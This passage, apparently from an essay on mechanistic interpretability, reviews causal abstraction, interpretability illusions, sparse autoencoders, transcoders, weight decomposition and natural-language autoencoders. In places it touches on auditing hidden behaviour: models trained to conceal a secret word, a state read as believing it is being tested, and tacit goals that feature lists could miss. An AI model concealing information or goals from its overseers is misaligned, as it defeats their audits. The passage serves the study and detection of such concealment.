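They also removed the plane from the activations, much as Harding's criterion of use would suggest. Accuracy on ordinary sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% when they removed random planes. The drop is slightly larger than expected by chance, and models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, but Llama seems to hardly need this plane for addition. It may still represent the carry somewhere else, perhaps non-linearly.

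### The dispute over interpretability illusions

In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described a related problem they called an interpretability illusion. One direction separates the inputs but has no effect on the output. Another is dormant: it could change the output but doesn't distinguish the inputs in ordinary runs. A swap along a direction that combines the two can make the model behave as though they were connected. Makelov and colleagues argued that the result is misleading because it relies on activity that doesn't affect the later layers.

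Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation can also lie partly in directions that don't affect later layers. The small AND network from earlier supports this. Its output depends only on H1 + H2, so it doesn't change when one unit rises and the other falls by the same amount. We recovered the first input from that network with a rotation. Changing this input from 0 to 1 raises H1 by 0.94 and H2 by 0.34, which is the same as raising both by 0.64, then raising H1 and lowering H2 by 0.30. The second step doesn't affect the output, but the variable we recovered is still the first input.

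Sutter and colleagues regard these illusions as a special case of parasite features. A model may use a parasite's discriminative direction for another task, as it uses gender to choose between "he" and "she". The parasite's steering direction may be active in ordinary sentences with plural subjects. A swap may even produce a state that the model often reaches from other inputs, so checking for unusual activations won't always expose a parasite.

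A separate problem is non-identifiability, where the evidence doesn't single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues showed that several algorithms can fit the same network, and that one algorithm can fit different parts of it. Parasites can add more candidates. But even if only one algorithm fitted, and in only one place, it could still be a parasite.

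### Restricting the maps

The obvious reply to the 2025 theorem is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues recommend this when we have reason to think the network encodes the relevant variables linearly. This restriction rules out the table we made for the two-unit layer, and in the Pythia experiment linear maps did much better on the fully trained model than on the same model with random weights. But linear maps still allow parasites, and allowing only rotations makes parasites rarer without ruling them out.

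Using only linear maps also rules out some short summaries. Researchers have found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which linear maps can handle because we can swap the whole plane that contains the circle. But some recurrent networks store a symbol's place in the size of a vector, and a researcher limited to linear maps may have to describe several symbols together even though the network stores them separately. The assumption of linearity also becomes part of the context, because the evidence for the summary depends on it.

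### Testing on new inputs

We could instead require the small model to work on new inputs, as Geiger and colleagues' emphasis on generalisation suggests. Our table for the two-unit layer has no entry for a triangle, so it fails this requirement. The non-linear maps for indirect object identification worked on new sentences, but their accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues tested them on sentences with names that had not appeared in training. The maps had apparently learned something about particular names.

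However, parasites can pass a test on new inputs. The carry variable worked on sums that weren't in the map's training data. Sutter and colleagues also trained a map to make a sentence's topic (food or entertainment) control whether Llama called the sentence positive or negative. All the nouns and adjectives in the test were new, but swapping the topic still made the intended label about 37 times more likely relative to the other label.

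A better test is to predict what the network does with new inputs when nobody intervenes. The rule that feminine subjects take plural verbs fails this test. For addition, we could look for sums where the supposed carry variable has the wrong value. If Llama uses that variable, its answers to those sums should be wrong by 10.

The test can also distinguish the two equality algorithms. For two circles followed by a square and a triangle, the original circuit outputs "no", because only the first pair matches. The rival outputs "yes", because the first shape differs from the third and the second from the fourth. The example network, with the triangle coded as 2, outputs "no".

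This test favours short summaries, since a long list of exceptions is unlikely to help with new inputs. But it requires more context. When we claim that part of a network represents sameness, we have to choose and state the range of inputs for which the claim should hold. If we include only circles and squares, we can't tell the two algorithms apart by their answers.

### Counting the map as part of the explanation

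We could also accept that implementation is easy to achieve and hold explanations to a higher standard. The two-unit layer would then implement both equality algorithms, but we would still have to ask whether either of them explains the layer's answers. Geiger and colleagues treat a computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation, which should identify what makes a difference to the outcome and show what would have happened in other circumstances. We can look up what would happen after 240 different swaps in our table, but only because we filled in the answers ourselves.

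One way to make this precise is to count the length of the map, just as the Hutter Prize counts the length of the decompression program. The equality circuit has only three gates, but in the two-unit layer it also needs a table of 240 answers, or a rule for generating them. In the example network it needs no table, because B2 is 1 when H3 and H4 are equal. Some researchers have measured probes similarly, by the length of their descriptions.

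On this approach, a summary that looks short may be long once we include its map. We would also need another way to decide what a state represents. If a state represents whatever its algorithm assigns to it, the two-unit layer represents both "the second pair matches" and "the second and fourth shapes match". To choose between them, we would have to consider which algorithm explains more, and that means looking at other inputs and the rest of the network.

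Counting an explanation's length doesn't rule out parasitic directions, because specifying a direction in a layer of 4,096 units takes 4,095 numbers whether the direction is genuine or parasitic. An explanation also has to describe how the network itself gets from the cause to the effect.

### Keeping variables in whole blocks

A more recent approach is to decide which parts of the activations belong together and never mix one group with another. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) start with activations divided into blocks, each of which carries one variable of the small model. They prove that we can apply any reversible map within each block, and reorder the coordinates, without breaking any abstraction built on the blocks, as long as we keep track of which coordinates go with which variable. Any other reversible map breaks at least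 one such abstraction, though it may leave a particular one intact.

In the example network, we could replace H1 and H2, the block for B1, with their sum and difference. B1 would then be 1 when the difference is zero. Mixing blocks, by contrast, can make an intervention on one variable depend on the value of another. Suppose X1 and X2 are separate variables with values 0 and 1. We keep X2 but replace X1 with Y1, which is 1 when X1 and X2 differ. To set X1 to 0, we now have to copy the current value of X2 into Y1 instead of writing in a fixed value.

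Fixed blocks would prevent both tricks above if we always swapped whole blocks. Our table works only because Z1 and Z2 each depend on the whole layer. The gender parasite mixes G and N, and we couldn't mix them if they were in separate blocks. If they were in the same block, we would have to swap both, and the verb would still be "is".

The difficulty is finding the right blocks, which Zaghw and colleagues assume we already have. Earlier results show that certain methods recover the true blocks, a property called block identifiability, but only under assumptions about how the data arose. One such method uses additive decoders, which sum a separate contribution from each block. Zaghw and colleagues trained several small autoencoders of this kind on synthetic data, and interventions transferred between them had approximately the intended effects. These results don't establish whether the activations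 of a large language model divide up this way.

Using blocks needn't lengthen a summary, because a rule can still reduce a whole block to one value and ignore how the block stores it. But we have to record how the layer divides into blocks and which variable each block carries. If we transferred an intervention to another network and confused the block for B1 with the block for B2, we would change the wrong pair of shapes.

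## What do current interpretability methods keep, and what do they drop?

To test a causal abstraction, a researcher must first propose an algorithm. Most research on large language models instead starts with an automatic method that breaks the network into many small parts, and researchers then try to work out what each part does. Sparse autoencoders break up a layer's activations, transcoders break up the step from one set of activations to the next, and parameter decomposition breaks up the weights. Natural language autoencoders translate activations into English.

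### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network with one very wide hidden layer that learns to output the same activations it receives. The hidden layer may have millions of units, so it could simply copy its input. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, explains that researchers prevent this by penalising the hidden activations. Write h for the language model's activations at one layer and fᵢ for the activation of hidden unit i, which is never negative. Each hidden unit also has a direction dᵢ, usually of length 1. The output ĥ and the loss are

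```
ĥ    = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …
loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)
```

where b is a constant vector and λ sets the size of the penalty. The loss is lowest when a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary, add up to something close to h.

Researchers call each of these directions a feature, so a feature here is a vehicle. A person or a language model assigns its content later, by reading the passages that activate it most and writing a label. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the loss would be just as low if nobody could understand the directions.

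People can often understand the features in a dictionary. For example, Grindrod uses a dictionary for a one-layer language model to look up the word "growing" in the third sentence of *Moby-Dick*. Only four features are noticeably active. They respond to forms of "grow", the ending "-ing", words that tend to precede "me" or "myself", and verbs about parts of the body. Grindrod chose this word because it was an unusually clean example. Most words activate more features, some of which are hard to interpret.

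A sparse autoencoder trained on the first layer of the example network might learn four features, one for each unit. In that layer, either H1 or H2 is 1 if the first pair is mixed, depending on the order of the shapes, and H3 and H4 work the same way for the second pair. The four features reconstruct every state exactly, with a sparsity penalty of λ for each mixed pair. They keep the order of the shapes, which the network never uses. None of them stands for "same", because both features for a pair are inactive when its shapes match. The loss depends only on the layer's activations, h, so it can't favour the distinctions that matter to the next layer.

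### Larger dictionaries

Suppose we now allow eight features instead of four. The autoencoder can add one for each of the four ways in which both pairs can be mixed. The state (1, 0, 0, 1) then needs one feature with an activation of 1.41 instead of two with activations of 1:

| Mixed pairs | Share of inputs | Penalty with 4 features | Penalty with 8 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
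| One | 1/2 | λ | λ |
| Two | 1/4 | 2λ | 1.41λ |
| Average | | λ | 0.85λ |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the layer perfectly, but the larger one has a lower loss. In the larger dictionary, the feature for H1 is active only if the second pair matches, so its label would have to mention both pairs, even though H1 depends on only one.

Grindrod describes the same problem in language models. A small dictionary might have five features, for circle, square, red, blue and green. A larger one can instead have six, one for each combination such as "red circle", so that only one is active at a time. Replacing a broad feature with several narrow ones is usually called feature splitting. In a related problem, feature absorption, a dictionary's feature for women's names stops responding to "Lily" because another feature represents that name specifically and training penalizes using both. Anyone who relied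 on the general feature to find women's names would miss "Lily".

In 2025, Bussmann and colleagues introduced Matryoshka autoencoders to reduce both problems. The method divides the dictionary into nested groups and requires the smaller groups to reconstruct the activations without the rest, which encourages them to learn general features. Grindrod sampled 25 features from one of these dictionaries, for the model Gemma 2 2B. Even the most general group included a feature for error handling in one kind of programming, so he doubts that the method has found basic units of meaning.

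Single directions can't capture some structure. If a model arranges the days of the week evenly around a circle, a dictionary can give each day its own feature. The cosine between neighbouring days is 0.62, so the angles between the features preserve the order of the week. A list of seven labelled features omits this order, and ablating only the Monday feature doesn't test whether the model uses the circle.

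The reconstruction is also incomplete. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) cites a test in which researchers replaced one layer of GPT-4 with the output of a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as it had after 10% of its training. The autoencoder clearly left out something GPT-4 needs to predict text well, but we can't identify it from the autoencoder's features.

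### Could a complete list describe the network?

According to the strong feature hypothesis, everything a network computes with is a direction, and each direction has a meaning a person could understand in isolation. If this were true, a long enough list of features would describe the whole network, and someone could check its safety by reading the list. The weak version is only that networks represent many things as directions, and it has good support.

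Critics of the strong version doubt that a fixed set of simple meanings exists. "Dog" might be one concept or a combination of breeds. Adding features doesn't settle this, because a large enough dictionary could have a separate feature for every training example, which would let it reconstruct them all without explaining anything.

They also argue that some variables only make sense within a procedure. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the value 7 in that counter may not correspond to anything in the input or output. A researcher who looked at which inputs produced the value 7 might find no pattern. The counter still has a clear role in the program, so we could understand it by looking at the steps before and after it.

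Drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they argue that a system can know something without having a separate state that represents it. Suppose a chess program prefers one move to another because it searched 200 moves ahead. The program stores its preference, but it may not store a reason anywhere. Dennett calls this kind of knowledge tacit. If a language model had a tacit goal, we could search a complete list of its features without finding the goal.

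I think the argument about tacit knowledge rules out guarantees, but it doesn't show how common such knowledge is. Engineers wrote the chess program's search routine, and I would be surprised to find one like it in a language model's weights.

Another argument accepts that every feature is a single direction and still rejects the dictionary. Imagine a model that represents 1,000 animals in a space with 50 dimensions, one for each attribute, such as size or furriness. Some of its components look up facts about rabbits, and others respond to anything furry. Let the vector for a rabbit be (0.8, 0.6), with furriness as the first number and smallness as the second. A component that reads along the rabbit direction gets 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, while components that read the attributes get 0.8 and 0.6. If we put all three directions in a dictionary and use these readings as their coefficients, we get

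1 × (0.8, 0.6) + 0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 1) = (1.6, 1.2)

which is twice the actual activation. Halving the coefficients fixes the sum, but then they no longer match what any component reads. If we keep only the animals, a component that reads furriness has up to 1,000 small connections to explain.

If a component reads the particular combination of attributes that makes up "rabbit", we need that combination to explain what the component does, even if one would not call it a feature. In the example network, the next layer reads H1 + H2, so the direction (1, 1) carries the distinction between "same" and "different", but the autoencoder's dictionary contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead. This is a reason to look first at what the weights do with activations, as Nina recommended.

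### How features combine into relations

A sum of feature vectors can't show how the features are related. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, give the example of a duck perched on a capybara. Adding a duck vector to a capybara vector gives the same result whichever animal is on top.

A network could distinguish the two scenes by transforming one of the vectors before adding it:

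r = x + Ay

Suppose a network represents one animal on top of another as x + Ay, where x is the animal on top, y is the animal underneath, and A is a fixed matrix. Let the duck be (1, 0, 0, 0), let the capybara be (0, 1, 0, 0), and let A move the first two numbers to the last two places. A duck on a capybara is then (1, 0, 0, 1), and a capybara on a duck is (0, 1, 1, 0). A sparse autoencoder would probably find four features, two of them for ducks. Wattenberg and Viégas call these echo features. The two duck directions are at right angles, so we would need to know A to see that they stand for the same animal.

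Echoes could also explain why, in several studies, the best direction for predicting a behaviour wasn't the best one for changing it. Suppose each token carries a vector v if it is toxic, plus Av if the previous token was toxic. A probe trained on harmless tokens that follow toxic ones would learn to detect Av. But subtracting Av may do little to make the next token less toxic if the model relies more on v.

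Other ways of combining vectors might hide features completely. If a network stores a pair of features by multiplying them, 1,000 features can produce a million combinations, and many will be too rare for an autoencoder to learn. There is also some evidence that language models link related words by giving them matching identification vectors. These vectors could be different in every text as long as they match each other, so we couldn't label them one at a time, just as no single value of B1 means "same" when C checks whether B1 and B2 agree.

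Wattenberg and Viégas describe their arguments as conjectural, and most of the arguments concern idealised cases. They suggest looking for a single matrix that pairs up many redundant features in a real model. Finding one would be strong evidence of echoes and would also help to organise the dictionary.

### What a list of features can do

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude. When they held the feature at a high value, the model talked only about the bridge and even claimed to be it. This is evidence that the feature can influence the model's output in the way its label suggests. Grindrod adds that the feature had to be more active than it normally gets, and that steering often makes a model produce nonsense.

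Labels also support predictions, and researchers usually evaluate labels by testing those predictions. They give the label to a person or a language model, ask where in a new text the feature will be active, and compare the answer with the feature's actual activations. Šekrst and Geld note that a label can pass this test by describing something that tends to occur with the feature's real content, and then fail on different data.

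A list of features also takes much less computation to use than a full account of what the network computes. Once we have a feature's direction, we can measure how strongly it is present in a layer of 4,096 units with 4,096 multiplications, and repeat this for every token in millions of conversations. An incomplete list is a minor problem if we want to find some examples of a model behaving badly, but a serious one if we want to show that there are none.

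### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Transcoders keep more of the connections between features. A transcoder learns to predict the output of one part of a layer from that part's input, using a few directions at a time. Each of its features therefore links a pattern in the input to an effect on the output. The part is usually the MLP, which processes each token separately.

Researchers often train a separate transcoder or autoencoder for each part of a model. For example, a set of 78 autoencoders covers the model Grindrod studied. Many features may be duplicated across such a set. A cross-layer transcoder reduces this duplication by letting one feature contribute to the output of its own layer and every later layer.

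Researchers can use these features to draw an attribution graph for a prompt. Its nodes are the active features, and its edges show how much each feature contributes to others and to the output. As Šekrst and Geld recount, Lindsey and colleagues used such a graph in 2025 to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph had a "Texas" feature between the question and the answer, "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed this feature and activated one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

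This is better evidence of content than a label, because the feature has both the expected cause and the expected effect. But the graph describes a substitute model built from transcoders, and matching outputs don't show that the substitute works like the original. Šekrst and Geld accept that the Sacramento result partly addresses this worry because it comes from the original model. The features still belong to the substitute, though, and interpreting each prompt's graph takes a lot of human work.

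The strengths of the edges can also be wrong. Many graphs estimate them from gradients, which measure the effect of a very small change. Suppose attention chooses between two tokens with scores of 10 and 0. It gives 99.995% of its weight to the first token, and a tiny change in that token's score hardly affects the weight. The gradient therefore predicts that lowering the score from 10 to 0 would reduce the weight by only 0.05 percentage points. The weight would actually fall to 50%, because the two scores would be equal.

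Transcoders also split features. Bushnaq and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 features on the same small language model, and nearly all the features were in use at both sizes. They concluded from the geometry of the extra features that most came from splitting rather than from discovering new features.

### Breaking up the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues try to avoid a substitute model by decomposing the original weights. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

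W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece, called a subcomponent, reads the activations along one direction, v, and writes the result along another, u. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. Δ is what remains of the matrix after subtracting the subcomponents, so the subcomponents and Δ always sum to the original matrix.

For each token, a separate network estimates how important each piece is, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the importance is 0, we should be able to remove all or part of the piece without changing the model's output. This must hold for every combination of unimportant pieces, not just when we remove them all. Training minimises five quantities:

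| Term in the loss | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Change in the output under the most damaging removals that a search can find |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Change in the output under random removals |
| Importance minimality | How many pieces each token needs |
| Frequency minimality | How often the same piece is needed, so that one piece doesn't do several jobs |
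| Size of Δ | How much of the weights the pieces leave out |

The first layer of the example network shows how this differs from a sparse autoencoder. We can split its weights into two pieces. One reads X1 − X2 and writes the result to H1 and, with the opposite sign, to H2. The other does the same for the second pair. If the first pair matches, the first piece contributes nothing, so we can remove it. If the pair is mixed, removing the piece makes the shapes look the same and reverses the network's answer. The network therefore needs this piece only when the first pair is mixed, which is the same distinction that B1 makes. The order of the shapes affects only the sign of what the piece reads.

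The requirement about combinations prevents splitting. Without it, we could invent a separate piece for every training example, make each one reproduce the right output, and call all the others unimportant. We would learn nothing about how the network works from such a lookup table. With the requirement, the other pieces may be partly switched on, so they interfere with the output and the decomposition fails.

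Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Of 38,912 available pieces, about 10,000 were in use, and each token needed 205 on average. When they varied the number of available pieces eightfold in other runs, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. VPD gave better predictions than transcoders with the same number of active parts, but this advantage disappeared when they trained both methods for the same objectives.

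The pieces also show relations inside attention layers, which transcoders have trouble breaking up. A piece of the query weights and a piece of the key weights together raise or lower the attention between two tokens, and the model's attention scores are the sums of these pairs' contributions. One pair made several attention heads attend to recent tokens, so studying one head at a time would have shown only part of the mechanism. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the pair's query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply.

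The decomposition is still approximate. The original model's loss on new text was 2.71. The loss was 2.72 with all the pieces but without Δ, and between 2.94 and 3.02 with only the important pieces, depending on the cut-off. The higher losses correspond to about a tenth of the model's training. The GPT-4 test gave a similar result, but here the pieces replaced the whole model except its input and output vocabularies.

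More seriously, some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces are harmful. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the worst combination and measured how far the output moved from the original. The Kullback–Leibler divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. They don't think a decomposition should survive every possible attack, because an adversary can make small amounts of noise from many unused parts add up. But they can't yet say how much robustness is enough. They also lack a general measure of how simple a piece is, and haven't yet explained how the pieces interact where the network applies its non-linear functions.

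### Describing activations in English

A natural language autoencoder replaces the dictionary with ordinary sentences. One copy of the language model, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector and writes a short description. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads the description and tries to produce the original vector. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the verbaliser's reward as

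reward = −2(1 − cos(h, ĥ))

so the highest possible reward is 0, when the reconstruction ĥ points in the same direction as the activation h.

Sentences can express relations that a list of features leaves out, such as which animal is on top. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the sentences are true. To keep them readable, the method's inventors first trained the verbaliser on summaries Claude had written, then penalised it for departing too far from that style. According to Šekrst and Geld, reconstructions at a single layer in each of three Claude models captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in activations.

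Šekrst and Geld argue that this shows only that a description identifies an activation. Given 1,000 activations, the number "417" could identify the right one without describing it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment by Chalnev. The descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations better than the descriptions did.

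The descriptions contain information about the model's state. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested models that had learned to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". Although the verbalisers had been trained on the original models, they named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. Models with different secrets received the same text, so the verbalisers couldn't have found the word by guessing what the text contained.

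In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations help to audit the model. Qwen was usually better at identifying a book's period, or a writer's age group or native language, from these descriptions than from the text itself. Every test score improved during the first 100 rounds of training, but the scores for historical period and for mentioning plausible methods in maths problems then fell while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that descriptions may drop information that is useful to an auditor but does little for reconstruction. A verbaliser could even score well on reconstruction by repeating the original text.

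Rewarding true claims and penalising false ones during a short final stage of training made the descriptions more accurate, but it also made the verbaliser less likely to mention concepts that researchers had artificially added to the activations. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague.

Longer training didn't help with questions about what the model would have done otherwise. In one test, Qwen answered a question wrongly after seeing a misleading hint, and a judge had to decide from the description whether Qwen would have answered differently without the hint. Bazzani and Mossing think the activations may contain little information about this. If so, that would be a serious limit for a causal role theory, since a state's role includes what would happen under other conditions.

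Interventions can test part of a description. In one case, a verbaliser's description indicated that Claude was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". Researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to Claude's activations. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld agree that tests like this show a causal connection, but point out that the result may be consistent with several contents. For example, a state that a verbaliser describes as "the model believes it is being tested" might only represent that the prompt looks artificial. Making the prompt more realistic would change the state under either interpretation.

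### Are isolated features compatible with holism?

Grindrod argues that holism, the view that an expression's meaning depends on its relations to other expressions, is compatible with a dictionary, which seems to list meanings one at a time. He starts from the observation that language models place words with similar meanings close together. In his view, a word's meaning depends on its network of similarities to other words, not on its position in any particular space.

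Features challenge this view because they suggest that a word's meaning is a combination of basic parts, as "king" might combine "royal" and "masculine". Grindrod replies that being able to rebuild a word's vector from features doesn't make those features parts of the word's meaning. If we printed every English word and cut the pages into ten columns, we could reuse many of the strips to make other words, but the strips wouldn't be units of meaning. He adds that the features dictionaries learn in practice are too specific, and depend too much on the size of the dictionary, to be the basic parts of word meanings. So he places features alongside words in the network of similarities.

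Grindrod's main worry is that the space is continuous. If there were a meaningful feature between every two features, the network would need infinitely many nodes. He thinks this is unlikely, because we wouldn't expect a meaning halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning". Times of day seem harder, because there is always a time between any two, but the network could treat time as one item with many values.

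A bigger problem is that features can keep their similarities to one another while the conditions that activate them change. This happens to the features for H1 to H4 in the example network. Their directions are at right angles in both dictionaries, but in the larger one the feature for H1, for example, is active only when the second pair matches. A holist could point out that the larger dictionary adds new neighbours, but then a feature's meaning depends on how many features the researcher asked for. Echoes cause the opposite problem, since two features for "duck" can have a similarity of zero.

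I think Grindrod shows that a holist can accept that features exist. He doesn't show that the similarities between features determine their meanings, and he acknowledges that a list of separately labelled features looks more like atomism, the view that each unit has its meaning independently of the others. To determine a feature's meaning, a holist would also need to know what activates it and what the network does with it. A sparse autoencoder records what activates a feature, but we need one of the other methods, or an intervention, to find its effects.

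### The four families compared

| Method | Unit | What it discards | Relations it keeps | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | A direction in one layer | Reconstruction error and later use | Angles between directions | Splitting and absorption |
| Transcoders with attribution graphs | A direction linking a layer's input to its output | Most of the workings of attention | Contributions between features on one prompt | Splitting, and a substitute that may work differently |
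| Parameter decomposition | A simple piece of a weight matrix | Pieces that an input doesn't need | Connections between pieces through the weights | Output changes under some removals of "unimportant" pieces |
| Natural language autoencoder | An English description | Details that don't help reconstruction | Relations that the sentences mention | False descriptions that still identify the activation |
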